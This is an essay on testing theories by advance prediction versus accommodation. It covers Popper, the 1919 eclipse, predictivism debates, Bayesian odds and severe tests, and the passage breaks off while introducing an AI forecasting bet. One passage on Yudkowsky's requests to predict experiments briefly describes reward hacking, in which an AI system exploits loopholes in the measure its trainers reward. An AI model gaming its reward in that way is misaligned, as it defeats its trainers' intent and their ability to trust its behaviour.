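# Committing to advance predictions as a test of theories

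## What does it mean to test a theory by predicting in advance?

Testing a theory by advance prediction means working out what to expect if the theory is true, writing that down, and only then looking at the result. Astronomers do this when they calculate where a star should appear during an eclipse and then photograph the sky, and forecasters do it when they publish a probability before an election. Writing down beforehand what would count as failure makes it harder to explain a failure away.

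A *theory* is an account of how something works, from which people can derive what they should and should not observe. A theory explicit enough to calculate with is usually called a *model*. An *advance prediction* is a recorded statement of what a theory leads someone to expect, made before that person knows the result. The experiment may already be over, as long as the person predicting has not seen the result. *Accommodation* means fitting a theory to evidence the theorist already had. For example, an astronomer accommodates when adjusting a planet's calculated orbit to fit last year's sightings, and predicts when saying where the planet will be next March. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the distinction back to early debates on scientific method, and philosophers still disagree about whether timing matters in itself. *Falsification*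 means showing that a theory is wrong by finding a result it rules out.

### Popper's demand for risk

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the best-known argument for judging theories by what they rule out. *Science* (Popper, 1962), the text of a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1953, dates the idea to Vienna in 1919. Students there were excited about four theories: Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", which explained behaviour through feelings of inferiority. Popper grew uneasy about the last three because their admirers found confirmation wherever they looked. His concern was not whether the theories were true, since few in his circle believed Einstein's theory either.

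Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case using the theory, then counted it as support.

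Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive into something admirable. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. If a theory fits either act equally well, learning which one took place is no evidence for or against the theory.

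Einstein's theory was in a different position. It implied that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight, so that stars near the sun's edge should appear slightly displaced, by an amount anyone could calculate. Observers could check this only during a total eclipse, when the sun's glare does not hide the stars. Two British expeditions did so on 29 May 1919, one on the island of Príncipe and one at Sobral in Brazil. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, set out three possibilities for a star at the sun's edge:

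- no displacement, if gravity does not affect light;
- 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), if light has weight and Newton's law holds;
- 1.75 arcseconds, if Einstein's theory of 1915 is right.

The best instrument, a 4-inch lens at Sobral, gave 1.98 arcseconds with an error of 0.18, according to figures collected in *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (Crispino and Kennefick, 2019). That differs from Einstein's value by a little more than the error, and from the Newtonian value by more than six times the error. The Príncipe photographs gave 1.61 arcseconds, with an error of 0.30.

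The exact number mattered because a shift of 0.87 would have passed as a success if Einstein had predicted only that the sun bends starlight. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. On this view, a confirmation counts only when it comes from a *risky* prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. Popper granted in a footnote that he had simplified the eclipse case, since about half of Einstein's effect follows from older physics if light is treated as a stream of projectiles.

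To get from Einstein's equations to marks on a photographic plate, the eclipse astronomers also needed *auxiliary assumptions*, premises about such things as instruments and conditions. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* credits Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine with the general point that hypotheses yield predictions only together with other hypotheses and background beliefs. At Sobral, for example, a second telescope had lost focus during the eclipse. If its magnification had also changed, its plates implied a shift of 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure; if not, they implied 1.52. Dyson gave these plates no weight. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded plates were sound and contradicted Einstein, and later writers turned this into a story about Eddington's bias.

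The evidence now favours Dyson. Crispino and Kennefick note that Davidson, who operated the telescope, had called its plates doubtful before anyone analysed them, and that a remeasurement in the late 1970s gave 1.55. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) reanalysed the data in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* and identified an error in Earman and Glymour's argument. Still, a predicted number cannot settle the subject of the long dispute, which was which photographs should count.

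Popper's verdict on Freud has held up less well than his account of the eclipse. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises, objected that Popper had made up the drowning-child case rather than taking it from Freud's clinical writings. Freud did sometimes say what would refute him. In 1895 he wrote that phobias in people with normal sexual lives would disprove his theory of anxiety. Grünbaum also derived a test that Freud had not spelled out. If paranoia comes from repressed homosexuality, as Freud held, it should become rarer where society stops punishing same-sex relationships. Grünbaum concluded that psychoanalysis is falsifiable but fails because analysts influence what their patients report.

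If Grünbaum is right, Popper misjudged psychoanalysis but had a fair complaint about many of the people who used it. Whether a theory forbids anything depends partly on whether its holders will say what it forbids. In a note to the lecture, Popper asked analysts to agree beforehand on which observations would refute psychoanalysis itself, rather than one particular diagnosis.

### The parts of a testable prediction

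Suppose a team that runs a website believes that slow pages drive users away. The team is about to halve its pages' load time, and it predicts that this will cut the share of visits that end without a click by at least a fifth within a month. That share was 40% in May, so the team is predicting 32% or less. The table compares this with a looser prediction the team might have made from the same belief.

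| Part | Testable version | Version that cannot fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Halving load time makes fewer visitors leave | A faster site gives users a better experience |
| Measure | Share of visits that end before the first click, from the server log, without bots | "Engagement" |
| Date | 1 to 30 June | "Over time" |
| Threshold | 32% or less, down from 40% | "A noticeable improvement" |
| Failure | Any figure above 32% | None |

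The looser version is safe because the team can tell a story for each outcome in June, much as Adler could for each patient. If visitors spend longer on the site, the team can say they are more engaged. If visitors spend less time, the team can say they are finding what they need faster. If more of them leave at once, perhaps the quick page answered their question.

The testable version can turn out to be wrong. Suppose June's figure is 36%. The prediction of 32% failed, even if somebody wants to call the drop in departures a success. The team can still believe that speed matters somewhat, but it has learned that speed matters less than it thought or that something else interfered. The prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the log counts visits correctly and that no big sale in June changes who visits. To account for a sale, the team could leave a random half of visitors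 on the slow pages and compare the two halves, provided it writes down the threshold for that comparison first.

Nosek (2017), in *Preregistration revolution*, imagines a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, finds a benefit on one, and decides afterwards that this was the relevant one. In hindsight, the researcher feels they expected this all along. If a useless treatment has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to help on any single outcome, and the five outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

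People who run forecasting competitions need precise predictions because they must decide who was right. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, complained that prominent pundits are skilled at seeming to make bold predictions. He said they describe vivid scenarios but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can measure their accuracy.

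Colleagues can agree on a word for likelihood yet mean different odds by it. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked the people behind the estimate what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an extract from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* on the site of the business school Wharton. Numerical probabilities avoid this ambiguity, but a single outcome rarely refutes one. A prediction market once put the chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare at 75%. When the court upheld the law, a journalist called the forecast wrong, although it had implied a 25% chance of that outcome. Someone who predicts in probabilities therefore has to say how a whole set of forecasts will be scored.

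The written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true are called *resolution criteria*. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, ask question writers to define their terms, state units and dates, name a source for the answer, and plan for edge cases, such as the source ceasing to publish. They also borrow the Clairvoyance Test from Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, so Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

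Even careful people get the wording of predictions wrong. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms didn't define "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide. A precisely worded question can also track something other than what the forecasters care about. The same article describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rule required confirmation from the US Department of Defense.

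The result that would count as failure is probably the easiest of the five parts to leave out, because a researcher can write a whole paper without stating it. Höfler, Kräplin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate What Is Claimed to Be Confirmed*, turned Popper's principle into an 11-item form for checking published claims. For one item, the user judges whether it is unclear which other results would have led to the opposite conclusion. Five of the form's creators tried it on a published claim that school bullying results in poor psychological conditions, and they disagreed about whether the hypothesis was clear enough to test. Some read it as a claim about causes and others did not. Ordinary readers are unlikely to do better than methodologists using a form designed for the purpose. *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigor by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine-Readable* proposes a stricter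 standard, in which researchers state a prediction so exactly that a computer could compare it with the data and report the result.

### Asking to see the code first

Not everyone welcomes a request to predict first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes one such case in a conversation about writing code to test ideas in AI, which opens *Blind Empiricism*, a chapter of the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). When people wrote code to test an idea he considered important, Yudkowsky wanted to see the code before they ran it, or at least before anyone told him the result, so that he could try to predict the outcome.

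One reason he gave was to test his own foresight. He expects that people working with smarter-than-human AI will at some point face experiments that kill them if they fail to foresee the danger, and he wanted to practise predicting results while mistakes still did little harm. His other reason was to protect his theory from misreading. If he could predict a result, the experiment had taught him nothing new, yet someone might still present that result as evidence against him. A recorded prediction would stop either side from changing the standard after seeing the result.

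A footnote to the chapter gives an example of the misreading he feared, involving *reward hacking*, in which an AI system finds loopholes in the measure that its trainers reward. Yudkowsky thought that making a weak system smarter will often make it more helpful, and that loopholes become a serious problem mainly once the system is too resourceful for its operators to foresee its strategies. Others shorten this to "smarter systems are always worse aligned". A researcher who then finds that a small system becomes more helpful as it gets smarter may claim to have refuted Yudkowsky, even though he would have predicted the same result.

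The complaint is fair, but the example also shows that the theory still lacks a threshold for how capable a system must be before the loopholes appear. Without one, no result from a weak system could count against the theory. By Popper's standard, Yudkowsky would need to give his critics that threshold, and predicting each experiment's result beforehand is one way to make it explicit.

People pushed back on the request, which surprised him. A technically skilled supporter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation he co-founded, continued to push back when he explained himself. He thought these people saw theory and observation as rivals. He suspected that when he said "make a prediction", they heard "make a prediction *instead of* doing the experiment", or "cling to the prediction and ignore the experiment". He conceded that the worry has some basis, because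 predicting helps only those who can drop a belief when the result goes against them, and most people are bad at that. But he thought that anyone who avoids models and advance predictions learns less from the same experiments, and ends up knowing only which things look alike on the surface.

This account is Yudkowsky's alone, and he asks readers to treat it as an "unfair and biased illustration" and offers his diagnosis only as a suspicion. Raemon, a commenter on the chapter, objected that an hour spent checking with each person would have produced an account that needed no such disclaimer. The people who pushed back may have had reasons that Yudkowsky left out or never heard. They might have thought that waiting for his predictions would slow the work, or that he would phrase them too vaguely to be proved wrong. The chapter is therefore weak evidence about how common the attitude is among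 AI researchers. His case for predicting first does not depend on that, since a person can read the code, write down a guess and then let the experiment run as planned.

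## Does it matter that the prediction came before the evidence?

An experiment on an AI system comes out the same whether or not Yudkowsky guesses the result first. Einstein's equations imply the same 1.75 arcseconds today as they did before the 1919 eclipse. If a theory fits a result, it is not obvious why it should matter which came first.

Many people feel that the order matters. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first predicts a result from her theory, runs the test and is right. The second collects her evidence first and then changes her theory to fit it. The third collects evidence in secret, fits her theory to it, publicly "predicts" what she has already seen, and runs the experiment again. She is clearly lying about something, but all three could end up with the same theory and the same data, so it is harder to say whether she is lying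 about anything that bears on the theory.

Philosophers were arguing about this by the nineteenth century. Critics of theories about unobservable things complained that anyone could adjust such a theory to fit any data. William Whewell, an English philosopher of science, replied that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill answered that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them much weight. Whewell's conclusion was certainly too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy among the false theories that critics credit with impressive records of new predictions.

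The economist John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921 and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He also explained why people believe in it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually has some other reason to propose it, whereas someone who proposes it afterwards may have no reason except that it fits the evidence. The earlier hypothesis is then better supported because of that other reason, so a pure guess gains no support from being made before the evidence is seen.

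*Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it. *Strong* predictivism is the view that prediction is better in itself. *Weak* predictivism is the view that prediction is a sign of something else good, such as a reliable method or a theory that isn't contrived. Keynes's explanation counts against the strong form and fits easily with the weak one. Most of the recent debate is about what prediction is a sign of, and whether people could check for it directly.

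### Evidence that helped to build the theory

According to an extreme version of strong predictivism, evidence doesn't support a theory if the theory's author used it to build the theory. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued for this view in the 1980s, reasoning that such evidence never had a chance of refuting the theory.

Colin Howson, a philosopher of probability, replied with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets black 620 times. They then propose that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. They built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, and the draws support it very well.

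Giere's argument fails because it confuses two claims. The person would have proposed a range that fitted the draws whatever they had been, but it does not follow that this particular range would have fitted them even if it were false. If only 40% of the tickets had been black, 620 black draws in 1,000 would almost never have happened. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds a case in which Giere's rule has an absurd consequence. A theory predicts a string of results, and a scientist then revises it to fit one more result as well as the earlier ones. Under Giere's rule, the revised theory would have no support because she designed it to fit all of the results, while the less adequate original would remain well supported.

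Evidence that everyone already has makes trouble for probability theory too. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers had known this for more than fifty years when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. On the usual Bayesian view, evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* if learning *e* raises the probability of *h*. By Bayes' theorem,

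p(h | e) = p(e | h) × p(h) / p(e).

If scientists are already certain of the evidence *e*, then p(e) and p(e | h) both equal 1 for a hypothesis *h*, so p(h | e) equals p(h). Mercury's orbit, which was already known, would then have given relativity no support, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*.

Howson proposed using the probabilities someone would have if they did not know *e*. Suppose a physicist who had never heard of Mercury's extra shift would give relativity a probability of 10%, and such a shift a probability of only 5% if relativity were false. On learning of the shift, the physicist should raise the probability of relativity to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. The calculation restores the shift's support for relativity, but nobody can say with much confidence what physicists would have believed without a fact they had known all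 their working lives.

Mercury's orbit also led philosophers to rely less on dates when deciding what counts as a prediction. Evidence is *use-novel* for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if the evidence was already well known. By this standard relativity predicted Mercury's orbit, provided that Einstein did not rely on the orbit when he constructed the theory. The standard makes more sense than going by dates, but it is harder to apply. As Douglas and Magnus note, it is fairly easy to find out when a scientist made a prediction and much harder to find out what she had in mind while building a theory. She may have shaped the theory to fit a familiar fact without noticing. A genuine advance prediction settles the question, because she cannot have used a result she had not seen.

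### What 99 correct calls reveal about the caller

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, gave the best-known argument for weak predictivism. In the first of two cases, someone watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, which land in no apparent pattern, then lists those results and predicts heads on the 100th toss. In the second, someone lists all 100 results before the first toss, with heads as the last entry, and the first 99 tosses match the list exactly. The people Maher asked put the chance of heads on the 100th toss at about a half in the first case and close to certainty in the second, although the theory and the 99 results are the same in both.

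Maher's explanation is that the correct calls are evidence about the caller's method. To keep the sums simple, he assumed that the method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing. Suppose the chance that somebody has a reliable way of predicting coin tosses is one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. After 99 correct calls, the odds that the method is reliable are therefore

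10⁻¹² / (1.6 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

Forty correct calls would be enough to raise the odds of a reliable method to about even. The person who reads back the tosses would get all 99 right with or without a reliable method, so the odds that they have one stay at one in a trillion, and their call on the next toss still has an even chance of being right.

This also explains what the scientist with the fake prediction lied about. She claimed that her way of arriving at theories had succeeded, when she had only repeated the results of the tosses.

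Maher set out many of the argument's limits. If people already know that a method is perfect, or that it is pure guesswork, they learn nothing more about it from a correct prediction. A peculiar set-up can even reverse the advantage of prediction. Suppose the experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in private and lets the subject see the first 99 results only when the last one was heads. Being asked to predict all 100 would then be a sign that the last toss was tails.

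The philosopher Eric Barnes raised a different worry, which Douglas and Magnus report. If the successful caller belongs to a huge community of people who predict coin tosses, their success may be luck, like a lottery winner's. Among a million people guessing 20 tosses, about one should get them all right by luck. For 99 tosses, it would take about 6 × 10²⁹ people to expect one such success, so Barnes's worry is much more serious for a short run of successes picked out of a crowd.

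Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed one detail of the example and made the advantage disappear. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. One person called them all in advance, the other only watched them, and both now say that the alternation will continue. Most people would trust the two about equally, because the pattern itself is strong evidence that something makes the coin alternate. Suppose the chance of this was one in a trillion before the tosses. A fair coin alternates for 99 tosses with probability (1/2)⁹⁸, since the first toss can land either way. Seeing the pattern therefore raises the odds that something makes the coin alternate to about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1, whether or not anyone called the tosses in advance.

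Lange concluded that the order of events does not itself matter. A random-looking list of tosses is normally an *arbitrary conjunction*, a string of separate claims in which the truth of one is no reason to believe the next. When somebody predicts 99 of them correctly, we infer that something we have not noticed connects the tosses. When the tosses alternate, we can see the pattern without relying on the predictor's success. Lange thought that prediction usually looks better because fitting theories to evidence tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions.

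Both sides have also turned to history, because coins are not much like scientific theories. Maher used the example of Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1871, which contained 62 known elements and some gaps. Mendeleev described in detail three undiscovered elements that would fill gaps in the table. Chemists were sceptical, but after they found two of the three, gallium and scandium, they came to expect the third. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before the third was discovered. Maher pointed out that going from 62 elements to 64 adds very little evidence. He thought the change in attitude made sense only if chemists were impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the new elements.

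Eric Scerri and John Worrall dispute this reading, and note that some of Mendeleev's other predictions were wrong. His table also organised a great deal that chemists already knew, so Douglas and Magnus judge it unclear whether that or the successful predictions persuaded them. There is a similar argument about Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light, which correctly implied that a round object's shadow should have a bright spot at its centre. According to Worrall, scientists at the time paid far more attention to Fresnel's account of the fringes of light along a straight edge, which they had known about for years.

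In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers on whether newly predicted phenomena are better evidence for a theory than known phenomena it explains. The same share of natural scientists and philosophers, 54.7%, said yes. Among social scientists, 36.4% said yes and 42.5% thought the two count equally. People may judge real theories differently from how they answer an abstract question, but the survey makes it hard to claim that scientists as a group take either side.

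### How much room the theorist had

Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, thought the trouble with accommodation, or fitting a theory to known evidence, is the temptation to fudge. A scientist who knows what result her theory has to produce may adjust the theory until it does, and may sincerely believe that the adjusted theory is natural. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Scientists can't adjust a theory in this way to fit a result they don't yet know.

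Worrall traced the problem to the theory rather than the theorist's motives. Many theories have a core claim and some *free parameters*, numbers the core doesn't specify. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can shine that light through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength from them. The fringes support that wavelength only for someone who already has reason to think light is a wave, and they do little to show that it is one. If the physicists then use the same wavelength to calculate the pattern from a single slit, and that pattern appears, the result supports the wave theory itself.

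Howson showed how the difference can arise from ordinary probabilities. Suppose two rival frameworks each start with a probability of 20%. The first implies the observed result. The second has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives that result, so the version with the right value starts at 2%. The first framework and the adjusted version of the second both fit the result perfectly, but the first is still ten times as probable. The calculation doesn't depend on when anyone proposed either theory.

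Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober made a related argument about *overfitting*, which means adjusting a model so closely to past data that it captures noise and predicts new data badly. If a spring stretches 2 mm per weight and measurements have a typical error of 1 mm, the readings for one to five equal weights might be 3, 3, 7, 7 and 11 mm. The best-fitting straight line misses each reading slightly, while a quartic, a curve with five adjustable numbers, passes through all of them. For six weights, the line predicts 12.2 mm, very near the true 12 mm, but the quartic predicts 43 mm.

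The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found in 1973 that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict by taking its fit to the data and subtracting a penalty for flexibility:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher score is better. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 mm, the logarithm equals minus half the sum of the squared misses, apart from a constant that is the same for every curve and can be left out.

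| Curve | k | Sum of squared misses | Score | Forecast for six weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | 44.8 | −23.4 | 6.2 mm |
| Straight line | 2 | 4.8 | −4.4 | 12.2 mm |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | −5.0 | 43 mm |

The flat line is too crude, and the quartic's perfect fit does not make up for its five parameters. Hitchcock and Sober argue that a scientist who has overfitted her data will tend to predict badly, so successful predictions are a sign that she has not overfitted. They did not claim that this always holds. If two scientists propose the same theory, or if anyone can calculate and compare the scores of their theories, it makes no difference who predicted the data and who accommodated it. Prediction helps when outsiders cannot see the theories or the methods behind them.

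The penalty does not fully replace prediction, because someone has to decide which numbers count as adjustable. Treating four of the quartic's five numbers as constants of nature leaves one parameter and raises the curve's score to −1, well above the straight line's. Fixing numbers this way is sometimes justified, but the formula cannot show whether it is. If the numbers were merely chosen to fit the first five weights, hanging a sixth reveals this immediately. Douglas and Magnus add that for a broad theory, such as Newton's mechanics, it is often unclear how many parameters there are.

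Machine learning gives another reason to be cautious about counting. A neural network with too much internal structure can overfit, memorising its training examples and then failing on new ones. But *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses cases in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still generalises well. Someone who treated a perfect fit as a warning would wrongly reject such a model, while a test on fresh data would show that it works.

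### When fitting the evidence is enough, or better

Economists often explain events after the fact. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* gives the example of a day when the dollar rises. Economists could attribute the rise to expectations of higher interest rates, good domestic manufacturing figures, or political trouble in a country with a rival currency. All of these explanations fit the rise, so fitting it is no reason to prefer one of them. Few people will have correctly forecast the rise, so a successful forecast does more to distinguish one explanation from the others.

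The same reasoning shows when accommodation is enough. Germany's hyperinflation of 1923 followed a rapid expansion of the money supply, and nobody has a plausible rival explanation, so the past evidence is sufficient. Past evidence is also sufficient when everyone accepts a theory and only needs to estimate a quantity. For example, astronomers who discover a moon of Jupiter can work out its mass from the movements of nearby objects without having predicted it in advance.

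Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to drop or invent measurements to make the data agree with it, but she could not have faked data to fit a theory she didn't yet have. Dellsén cites a meta-analysis in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, which is probably an underestimate. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments have raised this kind of suspicion. His theory implied three yellow peas for every green one, he reported 3.01, and the statistician R. A. Fisher later concluded that somebody had doctored the data from most of the experiments.

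Dellsén calculates a theory's probability by averaging its probability if the data are accurate and its probability if they are not, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a theory should have a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 30% if they are not. With 99% confidence in the data, its overall probability is 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 30%, or 79.5%. If confidence is only 95% because the scientist had a prediction to defend, it is 77.5%. Dellsén accepts that prediction may also have advantages. He thinks that in most cases it has both advantages and disadvantages, with no obvious way to tell which are larger, so for practical purposes scientists might as well treat prediction and accommodation as equal.

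That last step is doubtful. In the example, the penalty for possible fraud is two percentage points, while a long run of correct predictions can make a theory nearly certain even if the odds against it were a trillion to one. The penalty is larger where fraud is common or the theory depends heavily on one set of data, but scientists can remove it without giving up the prediction, for instance by having someone with no stake in the theory collect the measurements or by letting others repeat them. Dellsén himself grants that the advantage almost disappears for a person who gathered the data, and that faking data is a foolish risk where others can easily check.

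### If everyone could see how the theory was built

If readers could inspect the whole history of a theory, including every draft, every parameter and every result its author had seen, several of the arguments for prediction would lose most of their force. Readers could see which parameters the theorist had set from which data, and so apply Worrall's test directly. They could compare Akaike scores wherever the formula applies, and look for fudging and Lange's arbitrary conjunctions. Lipton's argument would still keep some force, because people are imperfect judges of whether a theory is coherent.

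Maher's argument holds up better, because seeing how a method works is different from knowing that it is reliable. The philosopher Roger White makes this case, comparing theorists to archers. An arrow in the bull's-eye is a sign of good aim only if nobody moved the target to meet it. Similarly, when a theory fits the data, either its author designed it to fit or her way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones. White argues that even a fully informed scientist cannot be certain how reliable her instruments and habits of reasoning are, so correct predictions would still teach her something about them. He counts this as a form of strong predictivism.

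In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that Maher never identifies a scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters, and that Maher's view is a less well-formulated version of Worrall's own. The coin example supports him about dates, since 99 correct calls would be just as impressive if the experimenter had tossed the coin the day before and locked the results in a drawer. White's point still holds, because the calls would be evidence of a reliable method as long as the caller had not seen the results.

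## How far should one correct or wrong prediction move us?

In Maher's example, 99 correct coin calls were enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one. Few theories face that many clean tests, and people often have to decide how much weight to give a single correct or wrong prediction. That depends on how probable the result was if the theory is true, compared with how probable it was if a rival theory is true.

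### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

If we write out Bayes' theorem for two rival hypotheses, *h₁* and *h₂*, and divide one line by the other, the probability of the evidence itself, p(e), cancels:

p(h₁ | e) / p(h₂ | e) = [p(h₁) / p(h₂)] × [p(e | h₁) / p(e | h₂)].

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Evidence that doubles the odds provides one *bit*. A ratio of r provides log₂ r bits, so a ratio of 8 provides three. Ratios from independent results multiply, so their bits add. In the coin example, a perfect method is always right and a guesser is right half the time, so each correct call gives a ratio of 2, or one bit. Forty correct calls multiply the odds by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

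Suppose the website team from earlier considers three theories about page speed. The table shows made-up probabilities for each June result under each theory.

| Visits that end without a click | Speed matters a lot | Speed makes no difference | Speed matters somehow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% or less | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 33–36% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| 37–43% | 8% | 80% | 25% |
| 44% or more | 2% | 5% | 25% |

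If June's figure is 31%, the likelihood ratio of "a lot" to "no difference" is 70/5 = 14, or 3.8 bits. A manager who had thought the odds were 3 to 1 against "a lot" should now think they are 14 to 3 in favour, a probability of about 82%. If the figure is 39%, the ratio is 10 in favour of "no difference", and the odds against "a lot" rise to 30 to 1.

"Speed matters somehow" never does badly, because every result had a 25% chance under it. But it makes a large gain only if the figure is 44% or more, which both rivals made very unlikely. It then beats "a lot" by a factor of 12.5 and "no difference" by a factor of 5. At 31% it falls behind "a lot" by a factor of 2.8, and at 39% it falls behind "no difference" by a factor of 3.2. At 36% it beats both, but "a lot" by a factor of only 1.25. The probabilities in each column have to add up to 100%, so a theorist who spreads them over many outcomes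 has little left for any one of them. If a theorist treats a hundred outcomes as equally likely, each has a probability of 1%, and a rival who gave 50% to the one that occurred would gain a factor of 50.

The same arithmetic works for forecasters. The *logarithmic score* of a forecast is log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the likelihood ratio between them, in bits. When the Supreme Court upheld Obamacare, the market that had given this outcome a 25% chance scored −2, only one bit below the −1 scored by anyone who had said 50%.

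The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 75% likely can expect an average score of −0.81 by saying so. Saying 95% to look bold lowers the average to −1.14, and saying 50% to look safe lowers it to −1.

### Severe tests

A likelihood ratio requires a specific rival theory. "Einstein is wrong" is too vague, because it covers countless other theories, and nobody can say how probable a given result is under all of them together. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, instead assesses the test itself, calling it *severe* to the extent that the hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false.

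The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of her examples, in which somebody averages a class's scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. Like the range proposed for Howson's urn, the average comes entirely from the data, but it passes a maximally severe test because a false average would not fit the scores.

The other example is a study that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1959. Its investigators compared many experiences in infancy, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. They found some high correlations, but they had the same problem as the researcher with five health outcomes, on a larger scale. If each comparison between unrelated things has a one-in-twenty chance of looking significant, 100 independent comparisons have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one false finding. Mayo concludes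 that a correlation picked out afterwards in this way has not passed a severe test.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo uses two different definitions. For the class average, she asks whether that particular average would fit if it were false. For the infant study, she asks how easily the search would turn up some correlation. The class average would fail by that second standard too, since the calculation always produces an average that fits. Mayo replied that the two versions express a single idea. Asking how often a procedure would lead people to accept something false does seem to cover both cases. Averaging a list of scores almost never leads to this error, while searching a hundred correlations nearly always does.

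Bayes' rule leads to similar caution. Suppose that one in a hundred of the correlations is real, and that a real one has an 80% chance of looking significant, compared with 5% for one that isn't real. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16, or four bits. But the odds started at 99 to 1 against, so the correlation still has only about a 14% chance of being real. The same four bits would be much stronger support for a hypothesis that someone already had good reason to propose, rather than one found by searching through many correlations.

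### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky put numbers of this kind on record in a dispute with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, whereas Yudkowsky thought it might leap ahead abruptly. In November 2021 they found that they gave different odds to an event involving the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems and prove their answers. About the top 8% win gold, which requires full marks on four or five of the six problems, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

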